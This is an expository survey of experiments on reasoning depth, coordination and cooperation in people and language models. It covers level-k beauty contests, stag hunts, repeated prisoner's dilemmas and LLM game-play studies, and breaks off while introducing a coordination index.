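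The argument that deeper reasoning helps agents coordinate is weaker than it seems. It assumes that deeper reasoning lets players predict their partners. In the level-k model, it does so reliably only for a player who is exactly one step ahead, and two players can't both be one step ahead of each other. Deeper reasoning is therefore most useful to an agent that has to coordinate with a simpler, more predictable one, and much less useful to two equally strong agents.

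In these models, agents that reason equally deeply can still coordinate, but their success comes from payoffs that make the good equilibrium the safer choice, a shared sense of what stands out, a habit of thinking as a team, or a belief that the other side will stop reasoning at a sensible point. A more capable AI system might well have more of some of these. If so, it will coordinate better than a weaker system without reasoning more deeply about its partner.

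## How deeply do people and language models reason about other players?

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt measure reasoning depth poorly, because players at levels 1 and 5 make the same choice. Economists mostly use the guessing game described earlier, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. They call it the *beauty contest*, after John Maynard Keynes's 1936 comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition. Readers won by picking the faces that other readers would pick, so the clever ones ignored their own taste and tried to work out what other readers would expect others to like.

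### How researchers read a level from a guess

In the level-k model, guesses start from an average of 50 at level 0 and fall by a third with each step, to 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. A level-$k$ player guesses

$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k,$$

which approaches 0 as $k$ grows. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, because if the highest guess is above 0, whoever made it has a better chance of winning with a lower one. To measure a player's depth, researchers run the formula backwards. A guess of 22 counts as level 2, and a guess of 11.2 as level 3.7.

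The level given by the formula above depends on the assumed starting point. A player can also reason down from 100. Two thirds of the average can never be above 66.7, so no sensible player guesses more than that, and if nobody does, no sensible player guesses more than 44.4. Someone who stops there and guesses 44.4 has taken two steps, but the formula gives level 0.3.

### What people do

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the contest in classrooms. Groups of 15 to 18 people played four rounds, with a prize of about $13 a round. In the four groups where the target was two thirds of the average guess, the average first guess was 36.7 and nobody guessed 0. Almost half of the first guesses were close to 33 (level 1) or 22 (level 2), and at most a tenth were at level 3 or deeper.

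The average target in those groups was therefore about 24.5, and a player who knew this would not have wanted to reason very deeply:

| Level | Guess | Distance from a target of 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 24.5 |

Level 2 does best. Level 3 does slightly worse than level 1, and the equilibrium guess does almost as badly as a guess of 50. A low guess that comes from overestimating the other players is a mistake, even when every step of the reasoning is valid.

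Guesses fell from round to round because people took the same number of reasoning steps from a lower starting point. Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, and found that the most common depth of reasoning was two steps in every round.

People reason at similar levels in other games. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson (1994) had people play a series of different games once each, and found that they took one or two steps of reasoning or played the equilibrium. Their 1995 follow-up helped establish the practice of estimating what share of players is at each level. According to Camerer and colleagues, such estimates put many people at levels 0 to 2, with a median of 1 or 2. They fitted their own cognitive hierarchy model to 24 sets of beauty-contest data and got a median of 1.61 steps. Averages between 1 and 2 also fit the results of nearly a hundred other games.

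These levels describe what people did against the opponents they expected, so they may understate what people *can* do. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player contest against other students and then against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, mostly because more students chose 0 against the models. Students who chose 0 said they expected the models to reason well or, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Both models had guessed 50, so the students who chose 0 still won, as they would have with any number below 50. But their mistaken expectations changed their apparent level without any change in their ability.

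### Language models in the beauty contest

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Because the models all come from one family, differences between developers don't affect the comparison. Each model played a single round of the contest as one of 18 players, and Teo collected 30 guesses for every combination of settings.

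Teo concludes that depth rises with size, but the evidence from this game is weak. At three of the five settings for randomness, the average guess fell steadily across the models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Four models would fall in that order by chance one time in 24. The other two sizes did not fit the pattern. The 3-billion model guessed about 0.9 when Teo compressed its parameters to 4 bits each, 44.5 at 8 bits and 39.2 at 16 bits. The formula converts these guesses to levels 10, 0.3 and 0.6, even though the model is nominally the same. The largest model answered 44.44 at every setting, with almost no variation. That is exactly two steps down from 100, so the model may have eliminated high numbers twice and stopped, or it may have picked up the number from a text about the game, and the guess alone doesn't show which.

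Teo also had the models play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. People in a comparable experiment cut their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round, out of 20. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But when Teo announced that a round was the last, this model kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five settings. Teo infers that the models recall a level of play that goes with a type of game, such as "repeated, no fixed end", and stick to it without working through the rounds.

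This fits the data, but it describes habits in a public goods game more than depth of reasoning. Contributing nothing is the dominant action in that game, so selfish players at every level from 1 up would contribute nothing in every round. A model that keeps contributing may be failing to reason ahead, or it may be acting as if it valued the other players' tokens. Teo's other measure of depth has the same weakness. When Teo told the models what the others would contribute, the 32-billion-parameter model raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model by only 0.12 to 0.23. This measures reciprocity, and people score 0.5 to 0.7 on it. Teo also notes that more capable models in another benchmark do defect in the last round, so the finding may not extend beyond fairly small models.

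Some of the same models do adapt when a beauty contest is repeated. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi describe the experiment in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model played five rounds with guesses from 0 to 200 and a target of half the average. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models lowered their guesses over the rounds, while the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models kept theirs within a narrow band.

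Nagel's result with people is a reason to be cautious about calling this deeper reasoning. When Natarajkumar and colleagues put the four model sizes into one game and asked each to predict the next average, even the largest model guessed too high. It predicted 70 when the average was 39, and 50 when it was 27. The smallest model's last two predictions, 38.75 and 26.5, were each the previous round's average.

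### Games that separate ten levels

The beauty contest has two drawbacks as a test for language models. Their training data contain decades of writing about it, and the guesses at higher levels of reasoning are all close to 0, so those levels are hard to tell apart. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, therefore built four games in which each level up to 9 or 10 has a different best action.

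In a simple game for measuring depth of reasoning, two players each name a whole number from 50 to 70 and earn that many points. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the other's earns 24 more, and one whose number is exactly 1 below earns 8 more. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and names 70. A level-1 player makes the best response to 70, which is 68 and earns 92 points. A level-2 player makes the best response to 68, which is 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

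A model could get these answers without reasoning about other players, by noticing that each level subtracts 2. The fourth game guards against this. Five players in a ring each name a number from 1 to 20 and earn that number, plus a bonus of 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number, or 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. From level 0 up, the right answers start 20, 17, 14, 11. Continuing the pattern would give 8, which earns 18 points when the neighbours name 11. But naming 18 earns 21, so the next answer is 18, followed by 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13.

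Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with about 3,200 trials for each. In a quarter of the trials, they described the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and the model had to reason one level deeper. In the rest, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to use them to work out what to expect. The amount of random variation in those moves differed between versions, and the table gives results for the version with the least. Each entry is the range across models.

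| Game | Told the level: exact | Told: within one level | Past moves: exact | Past moves: within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 96–100% | 81–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 96–100% | 10–18% | 78–90% |
| Dividing a prize of 20 | 49–88% | 89–94% | 1–3% | 1–6% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 81–98% | 55–66% | 56–71% |

When they knew the opponent's level, three of the four models chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet had the lowest exact score in every game, but it was nearly always within one level. Its written reasoning got each step right but used the wrong number of steps. Above level 4, it tended to stop one step early. The researchers also switched at that point from describing the opponent in words to naming its level, so either the wording or the greater depth could be the cause.

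The ring game is the best evidence so far that models can compute these steps. A model that kept subtracting 3 would be right at only three of the nine levels that count. Three of the models were right in 71% to 87% of trials, and nearly all of Sonnet's wrong answers were off by one level, a pattern that subtracting 3 would not produce.

Much of the drop in the models' results with past moves may come from the scoring rather than from a failure to understand opponents. Zhang and Sarkar counted an answer as correct if it was the best response to the opponent's intended move, but the models saw moves scattered around it. In the prize-dividing game, each player demands a share from 1 to 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the lower one earns 80% of its value and the other earns nothing. A level-1 opponent means to demand 19, so the "correct" answer is 18. But with the variation Zhang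 and Sarkar added, such an opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time and often demands less. Demanding 18 then earns 5.9 points on average, while demanding 15 earns 10.5. In the auction, the best bid against a scattered level-1 opponent is one above the "correct" bid, and most of the models' answers were within one level. A model that allowed for the variation would have scored close to zero in the prize-dividing game and been slightly off in the auction.

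The test with past moves also requires less depth of reasoning than it appears to. A model that sees an opponent repeatedly name 60 can answer 58 after one step, without working out why the opponent names 60. Zhang and Sarkar checked how often the models wrote that the opponent was reasoning about them. This ranged from 6% of these trials for Sonnet to 66% for DeepSeek, and each model was more accurate when it did so. The link does not hold across models, since Sonnet did this least often but had the highest overall accuracy, about 21%.

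### Reasoning about others or continuing a trend

A model that plays better after seeing earlier rounds may be reasoning better about the other players, or it may just be continuing a pattern in the numbers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tried to separate the two using groups of 50 agents, with each group running entirely on GPT-5 or entirely on Qwen3-Plus. In each of six rounds, the researchers announced a price and every agent decided whether to join a project. Agents who joined earned a private value between 0 and 49, plus a bonus for every participant, minus the price.

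With a bonus of 0.25 per participant and a price of 27.49, an agent with a private value of 20 gains by joining only if at least 30 agents take part. It therefore has to predict what the others will do, while they face the same problem. The game has one equilibrium for each price, which doesn't depend on earlier prices. Liu and colleagues reasoned that agents who worked out the equilibrium would do equally well whatever the order of prices, while agents who followed trends would do better when prices moved steadily in one direction.

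The order of the prices did affect how close agents came to the equilibrium. GPT-5 agents that could see the last three rounds missed it by 0.8 participants when prices rose steadily, and by 7.3 when prices alternated between high and low while moving toward the middle. With a bonus of 0.75, which makes the other agents' choices more important, they missed by 5.6 and 14.2 participants, respectively. Qwen3-Plus was less accurate but followed the same pattern.

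Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly extrapolate, and that the benefit of seeing earlier rounds largely disappears without a trend, but their figures are less clear-cut. In a second jumping order, which started in the middle and moved outwards, GPT-5's error fell from 17.2 to 3.3 participants when it saw three rounds of history. Errors without any history also ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 across orders. Agents that can't see earlier prices can't know the order, so something other than extrapolation must have caused part of the variation.

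The equilibrium is also a debatable standard. An agent should ignore the past only if it is sure the others are playing the equilibrium, and here they weren't. So it was reasonable to predict the next turnout from earlier ones, much as Nagel's subjects started from the last average. The experiment still shows that history can improve a model's predictions without deeper reasoning about others, so better play over time is weak evidence that a model is reasoning more deeply.

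### Capability, effort and depth can come apart

Whether a model works through the steps or recalls an answer seems to depend on the model and the task. Small models that had to answer with just a number behaved in ways consistent with recall. Newer models that reasoned in writing and were told how deep to go could carry out nine or ten steps in unfamiliar games. But a model that can take ten steps on request may take one or none when the prompt doesn't mention levels. People differ in how deeply they reason, whereas Teo found that copies of one model cluster around one or two guesses, and that making their output more random only spreads the guesses around those same values.

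An earlier experiment shows that a single measure of depth can be misleading. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) had models from 2024 play a beauty contest with only two players. In this version 0 can never lose, because two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one. GPT-4o's average guess was 11.2, which is level 3.7 by the usual formula. A group of 130 professionals with training in game theory guessed 27.7 on average, or level 1.5. Yet 36% of the professionals chose 0, as did 10% of a group of students, while none of the models ever did.

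Trencsenyi and colleagues also counted the steps of reasoning about the opponent in the models' written explanations. GPT-4o averaged 2.3 steps, although its guesses put it at level 3.7, and Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 2.2, although its guesses put it at level 1.3. Writing out more reasoning doesn't reliably add depth either. In Natarajkumar and colleagues' experiment, instructions to reason step by step made the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models lower their guesses faster, but the two smaller models' guesses stayed in their narrow band.

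Switching on a model's reasoning mode, or replacing the model with its successor, therefore doesn't necessarily change how many steps ahead it reasons about other players. Experimenters need to measure that separately, for example through the model's predictions of its partner's move or its play in a game like the ring game.

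## Do people who reason more coordinate or cooperate better?

Economists who study coordination and cooperation in people seldom measure reasoning depth in the same experiment. More often they give their subjects an intelligence test, which measures something closer to general capability, or control how long they may think, which is the nearest human counterpart to reasoning effort. Some of the best-known coordination experiments did neither, but they show the difficulties a good reasoner faces.

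### Coordination without talking

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 students played a stag hunt with seven options instead of two. In each of ten rounds, every student chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same number, whichever number that is, and the payoff-dominant equilibrium is for everyone to choose 7.

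In the first round, 33 of the 107 students chose 7 and only 2 chose 1. But the lowest number in a group of 15 depends on its most cautious member, and no group's lowest number was above 4. Students who had chosen too high a number then lowered their choices, which pulled the lowest number down further. By the tenth round, 72% of students were choosing 1, the worst equilibrium, and any student who raised their number alone only lost money.

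The level-k model correctly predicts the end of this slide but not the beginning. A level-1 player in a group of 15 expects the 14 others to choose at random, and the chance that all of them choose 2 or more is about 12%. Moving from 1 to 2 therefore costs 10 cents and brings in 2.3 cents on average, so players at level 1 and above should choose 1 at once, but hardly anyone did. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, explains the slide as gradual adaptation by people who were unsure what the others would do. When van Huyck and colleagues had students play in fixed pairs instead, most pairs climbed to 7. Each student in a pair had only one other person to worry about, and there is no reason to think these students were better reasoners.

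Players who can't talk usually rely on focal points to coordinate, but focal points are fragile. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs choose between the labels X and Y and paid them only if they matched. When a match paid each player $5 whichever label they chose, 76% of people chose X, so two random players would match 64% of the time. They then changed the payoffs so that matching on one label paid the first player slightly more and matching on the other paid the second player slightly more, as in the battle of the sexes.

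| Pay at own favourite / at the other's | First players choosing their favourite | Second players choosing their favourite | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.10 / $5 | 22% | 28% | 38% |
| $6 / $5 | 67% | 61% | 46% |
| $10 / $5 | 64% | 60% | 47% |

A difference of 10 cents was enough to lower the chance of matching below the 50% that coin tosses would give. Most players chose the option that favored the other player when the difference was small and the option that favored themselves when it was larger, so in both cases they tended not to match.

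Level-k reasoning can produce this reversal. Suppose that level-0 players lean slightly towards their own favourite and choose it 53% of the time. A level-1 player who gives way then has a 53% chance of earning $5, or $2.65 on average. Insisting earns an average of $2.40 when the favourite pays $5.10, but $2.82 when it pays $6. So level-1 players give way in the first game and insist in the second. In the first game, thinking about what the other player wanted led players away from X. They would have done better to ignore the extra 10 cents and choose X, as they did when the payoffs were equal.

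It is less clear how people use a focal point when it does work. One account is the cognitive hierarchy, in which players guess which option others would pick without thinking, then pick it too. The other is team reasoning, in which players look for a rule that would serve the pair if both followed it. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested the two accounts against each other in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They showed people sets of items and asked some simply to pick one, others to guess what a picker had picked, and others to try to choose the same item as a partner.

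According to the cognitive hierarchy, people trying to match should favour the items that pickers and guessers favour. Team reasoners may instead follow a rule such as "choose the odd one out", which works well for a pair when one item obviously stands out, even if hardly anyone would pick that item for its own sake. The Amsterdam results strongly supported team reasoning, and the Nottingham results supported the cognitive hierarchy. Bardsley and colleagues also asked participants about their reasoning and concluded that how people reason depends on the context. People may therefore have at least two ways of coordinating, only one of which involves predicting the partner.

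A simpler explanation than team reasoning is that people choose the best response to a partner they assume is choosing at random, as a level-1 player does when choosing High in the Hi-Lo game. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) designed games in which the two explanations predict different choices, and found that people's choices did not fit the random-partner explanation. This strengthens the case for team reasoning, though a cognitive hierarchy model in which level-0 players choose less randomly is harder to rule out.

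Unlike these experiments, *Patience, Cognitive Skill, and Coordination in the Repeated Stag Hunt* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2013) compared better reasoners with worse ones. Students at George Mason University played ten rounds of a stag hunt with the same anonymous partner, with the options labelled green and blue. After each round, players learned only their own earnings. Hunting hare always earned the same amount, so only a player who hunted stag found out anything about the partner's choice. The students also took a 45-minute Raven's test, which involves finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. To measure patience, the researchers offered them 20 choices between $10 the next day and a larger sum, from $10.50 to $20, a week later.

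Neither the players' scores on the Raven's test nor their attitudes to risk had a statistically significant relationship with anything they did or earned. Pairs who were more patient on average hunted stag together more often and earned more, but a player's own patience made almost no difference to that player's choices.

The same students also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for a separate study, in which cognitive skill did predict success. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues explain the difference by citing the economist Dennis Mueller's point that sustaining a good outcome requires much less of players in a repeated coordination game than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A null result from one experiment with ten-round games can't show that intelligence never helps people coordinate. But it does count against the expectation that better reasoners coordinate more easily on hunting the stag,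 and the contrast with the prisoner's dilemma is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning helped coordination more than cooperation.

### Time to think in a one-shot dilemma

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that people's first impulse is to cooperate. In their account, cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again and hear about one another. When people have time to think, they notice that the habit doesn't benefit them in an anonymous game they will play only once.

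In one experiment, groups of four strangers played a public goods game. Half the participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least 10 seconds. Among those who kept to the time limits, the fast group contributed about 15 percentage points more of their money. If this result is right, more reasoning makes people less cooperative even when they know the rules equally well.

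In 2017, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues published the combined results of 21 laboratories that had repeated this experiment to an agreed plan. Across all participants, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others, which is practically no difference. The fast group again seemed more generous, by about 10 points, when the researchers counted only those who had kept to the time limits, as the original study did.

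The two answers differ because of who is left out. About two thirds of the people under time pressure took longer than 10 seconds, while 7.5% of the other group answered too soon. Quick and slow deciders may differ in many ways, such as how well they understood the instructions or how generous they already were. Leaving out the slow deciders from only one group can therefore create a gap even if time pressure has no effect. The combined result isn't a strong test of what haste does, because most people under time pressure missed the deadline. But it removes the best evidence that thinking longer makes people selfish.

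If anything, more intelligent people are more generous in one-shot games. Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) had people play a trust game in which one player could send money and the other could then send some back. If both were selfish and knew it, the second player would return nothing, so the first would send nothing. People with higher intelligence scores sent more when they played first. When they played second, they returned more than others did after receiving a large amount and less after receiving a small one.

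Finding the selfish action in such games takes only one step of reasoning, which most adults can manage. Those who still cooperate have probably understood the game and care about something besides the money, or expect others to, so better reasoning gives them no new reason to stop cooperating.

### Intelligence in repeated dilemmas

Garett Jones (2008) collected repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many American universities and compared the cooperation rates with each university's average score on the SAT, the admissions test. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average. This evidence is indirect, because students at different universities also differ in wealth, age, subject and other ways that could explain the result.

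Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos removed much of this problem by creating the groups themselves. Their 2016 working paper, *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, appeared in revised form in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019. Students at the University of Warwick took a 30-question Raven's test. Two days later, the researchers invited those who scored above the median to one session and the rest to another, without telling them why. In each session, the students spent about 45 minutes playing repeated games with one anonymous partner after another. In total, 792 students took part, including those in sessions that were sorted by personality or not sorted at all.

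The prisoner's dilemma paid 48 points each for joint cooperation, 25 each for joint defection, 50 to a lone defector and 12 to a lone cooperator. In most sessions, each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, and in some the chance was 50%. Students in other sessions played a stag hunt, a battle of the sexes, or a variant of the battle of the sexes that allowed a compromise, in which both players gave way and earned 48 each. If only one player insisted, that player earned 52 and the other earned 12. If both insisted, they earned 10 each.

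| Game | Chance of another round | Gain from breaking a good arrangement once | Higher-scoring groups | Lower-scoring groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 75% | 2 points | Cooperation rises to 80–90% | Cooperation stays near 40% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50% | 2 points | Low in three of four sessions | Low |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 75% | 4 points | Compromise becomes more common | Compromise becomes less common |
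| Stag hunt | 75% | None | Soon settle on stag | Soon settle on stag |
| Battle of the sexes | 75% | None | Match about as often, take turns more | Match about as often, take turns less |

Intelligence made a large difference in the two games with a temptation to deviate, provided that another round was likely enough, but little difference in the two games where a player who deviates from a good arrangement loses at once. In the ordinary battle of the sexes, groups with higher intelligence scores were better at taking turns at their favourite outcome, by more than 10 percentage points. This made the outcome fairer but didn't raise the pair's total, which is 73 points whether the players take turns or stay with one player's favourite.

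### Why intelligence mattered where it did

Higher- and lower-scoring students cooperated about equally in their first 20 or so rounds, and the gap between them grew with experience. When asked afterwards, both groups gave similar answers about whether cooperating felt right or made them feel good.

Much of the difference came from what players did after a round in which both had cooperated. Defecting at that point gains 2 points in that round, but if the partner responds by defecting for good, it lowers the expected total over an average of four rounds from 192 points to 125. Lower-scoring students defected after mutual cooperation more often. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people fail to apply a rule that they know and can repeat on request. Psychologists have found that goal neglect is more common among people with lower intelligence scores.

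Small lapses add up, because a single defection can end cooperation for both players. If each player lapses 1% of the time, a cooperating pair has about a 2% risk of breaking up in any round. If each lapses 5% of the time, the risk is almost 10%. People paired with players who lapse more learn to expect defection and bring that expectation to the next game. Higher-scoring students were also, if anything, more consistent in defecting after a partner had defected, so partners earned less by exploiting them.

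The groups also chose different strategies. Proto and colleagues estimated from the last five games at the 75% setting that 87% of the higher-scoring students used some form of conditional cooperation, such as a grim trigger or tit for tat, and 4% always defected. In the lower-scoring groups, the shares were 53% and 44%. Even in those groups, conditional cooperation earned an average of 36 points a round and constant defection only 29, so always defecting was not a sensible response to unreliable partners. Higher-scoring students also played faster and so had more practice, but at equal experience, 21% of them always defected, compared with 43% of the lower-scoring students.

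When the chance of another round was 50%, most students in both groups defected. At a 75% chance, the grim trigger (cooperating until the partner defects, then always defecting) earns more on average than constant defection if a player is at least about 16% sure that the partner will cooperate conditionally. At 50%, the player needs to be 38% sure. By the end, about 40% of the higher-scoring students and 23% of the lower-scoring ones were conditional cooperators, so cooperating roughly broke even in the higher-scoring groups and lost money in the others. Higher-scoring students therefore cooperated when it was profitable, not unconditionally.

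Proto and colleagues' explanation deserves some confidence because they tested it further. They thought of it after seeing the prisoner's dilemma results, then invented the compromise game to test it in another game with a temptation in every round, and the results were what they expected.

The other half of the explanation, that intelligence makes no difference without a temptation, has weaker support. In the stag hunt, almost everyone kept hunting stag, and players broke a successful arrangement in only 0.8% of the rounds that followed one, so better reasoners had little room to improve. In the battle of the sexes, higher-scoring students seemed to break the pattern of turn-taking less often, though the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. A harder stag hunt, with large groups like those of van Huyck and colleagues, might show an effect of intelligence.

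Cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in the lower-scoring sessions than in mixed sessions, which did not sort students by score, and each player earned about 3.5 fewer points a round as a result. Cooperation in the higher-scoring sessions was not significantly different from that in the mixed ones. The stronger players in mixed sessions apparently led everyone to cooperate more, rather than exploiting weaker partners.

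Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, affected cooperation for a much shorter time than intelligence did. Groups of more agreeable students at first cooperated about 10 percentage points more than groups of less agreeable students, but the difference mostly disappeared with experience. Groups high in conscientiousness cooperated less, apparently because conscientious people tend to be cautious and cooperating with a stranger is risky.

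### A dilemma or a coordination problem?

The Warwick results are close to the opposite of the claim that better reasoning helps people coordinate but not cooperate. A defender of the claim could reply that a prisoner's dilemma in which another round is likely has the structure of a stag hunt, so the smarter groups were solving a coordination problem.

Some evidence supports this reply. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who hunt stag in a simple stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. Earlier researchers had little success finding personal traits that predict who tries to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that people who try to cooperate are less troubled by uncertainty about what others will choose, which is the obstacle in a stag hunt.

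But if that were the full explanation, intelligence should also have helped in the stag hunt, and it didn't visibly do so in either experiment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, unlike a stag hunt, each player can still gain 2 points by defecting in the current round even after both have settled on cooperating. Each has to give up those points every round for the sake of later rounds. Doing so is worthwhile in equilibrium but not automatic, and it takes patience and consistency more than insight into the partner's thoughts.

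Knowing who is smarter can also undo some of the benefit. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about one another's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because higher-scoring players trusted partners of lower ability less. In a battle of the sexes where the two players' preferred outcomes paid nearly the same, disclosure disrupted coordination because higher-scoring players tried to force the outcome they preferred. But in Alaoui and colleagues' experiment, labels for sophistication helped people coordinate. A label helps if both players infer the same thing from it about who will give way, but does harm if the smarter player takes it as a reason to insist and the other player doesn't agree.

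### What carries over to machines

Intelligence scores are related to reasoning depth but don't directly measure it. In repeated beauty contests, David Gill and Victoria Prowse (2016) found that people with higher scores moved towards the equilibrium faster. But extra steps of reasoning about a partner don't explain the Warwick results, because even a level-1 player chooses the grim trigger when there is a 75% chance of another round. The higher-scoring students were better at keeping to a profitable rule when they could make a small gain by breaking it.

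Deep reasoning about others is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to have that ability. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) tested an algorithm called S++, which has a set of ready-made strategies for leading or following a partner and switches to another when its results are disappointing. Among eight learning algorithms that played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, only S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. Two others, which predict the partner's next move from past moves and choose a response, settled just as quickly on mutual defection. Their method is a reasonable way to win a matching game but a poor way to build cooperation.

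Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also had 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, play four games of 50 or more rounds with one another and with the algorithms. Pairs of people often failed to reach a compromise that would have benefited both, and pairs of S++ players earned more on average. The participants would presumably have scored well above average on any test of reasoning, so a high score doesn't guarantee cooperation, even in a long game.

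The arithmetic of repeated games applies to any player, human or not, that acts on its payoffs, and an agent that loses track of its strategy will earn less. The Warwick experiment gives some reason to expect capability to help AI agents in repeated games.

The initial level of cooperation has different causes in people and in language models. Students playing an anonymous game bring habits from daily life, where others remember what they did, and many of them think cooperating is right. A language model's initial level depends on its training text and on how its developers trained it afterwards, so a more capable model may start higher or lower for reasons unrelated to its reasoning.

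The gap between the Warwick groups also appeared only after about five games, as players learned from one partner how to treat the next. A language model usually has information about earlier partners only if someone gives it a record of those games. Without that record, the closest human comparison is the students' opening rounds, in which the higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated equally often.

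## Do stronger models coordinate better when they cannot communicate?

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad comparison of language models across coordination games and social dilemmas, and it seemed to show the reverse of what the claim predicts. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 144 different two-player games for ten rounds each. They did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma and worse in games like the battle of the sexes. The journal version (2025) added Claude 2 and Llama 2 and reached the same conclusion.

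### Why GPT-4 failed to take turns

Akata and colleagues divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 scored 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family of games and 0.80 in the family that includes the battle of the sexes. But this score measures a model's own success, which in a prisoner's dilemma can come from defecting.

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. One of GPT-4's partners was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected for the rest of the game, so it scored 90 points and its partner scored 10. If it had cooperated in every round, it would have scored 72 and its partner 82. So the early models' success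 in these games isn't evidence that they cooperated.

Their failure to coordinate is more informative, because it lowered their scores. In the battle of the sexes, with the same payoffs of 10 and 7 as in the earlier table, GPT-4 played with another program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so it matched its partner half the time and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by following the alternation.

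GPT-4 could see the pattern in its partner's moves, but it didn't use its predictions when choosing its own moves. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round five on, and when it watched the same game as an outsider, it was right from round three on. When they had it predict before choosing, it began alternating in round five.

The models in this experiment had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing. The result therefore applies to models that hardly reasoned, and asking for a prediction added one step of reasoning about the partner. Akata and colleagues also tested 195 people, who each played both games against GPT-4. With the prediction step, people and GPT-4 chose the same option more often in the battle of the sexes and cooperated slightly more often in the prisoner's dilemma. People's scores rose only in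 the battle of the sexes. This modestly supports the claim, in a game where players can learn from their partner's past moves.

### Matching by reasoning and matching by habit

A player who meets a partner only once has no past moves to learn from. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments on focal points. In one question, two players each choose from Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, and they score if their choices match.

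To compare models with people, they used the *coordination index*, the probability that two players drawn at random from a group have made the same choice. If $n$ players answer and $m_j$ of them choose option $j$, then

$$\text{CI} = \sum_j \frac{m_j\,(m_j - 1)}{n\,(n-1)}.$$

Suppose seven of ten players choose Saturday night, two choose Friday lunchtime and one chooses Monday morning. The index is $(7 \times 6 + 2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0)/(10 \times 9)$, or about 0.49. Matching is easier with fewer options, so Aharon and colleagues multiply the index by the number of options. With five options, this gives 2.4. Players who choose at random would score about 1, and a perfect score would be 5.

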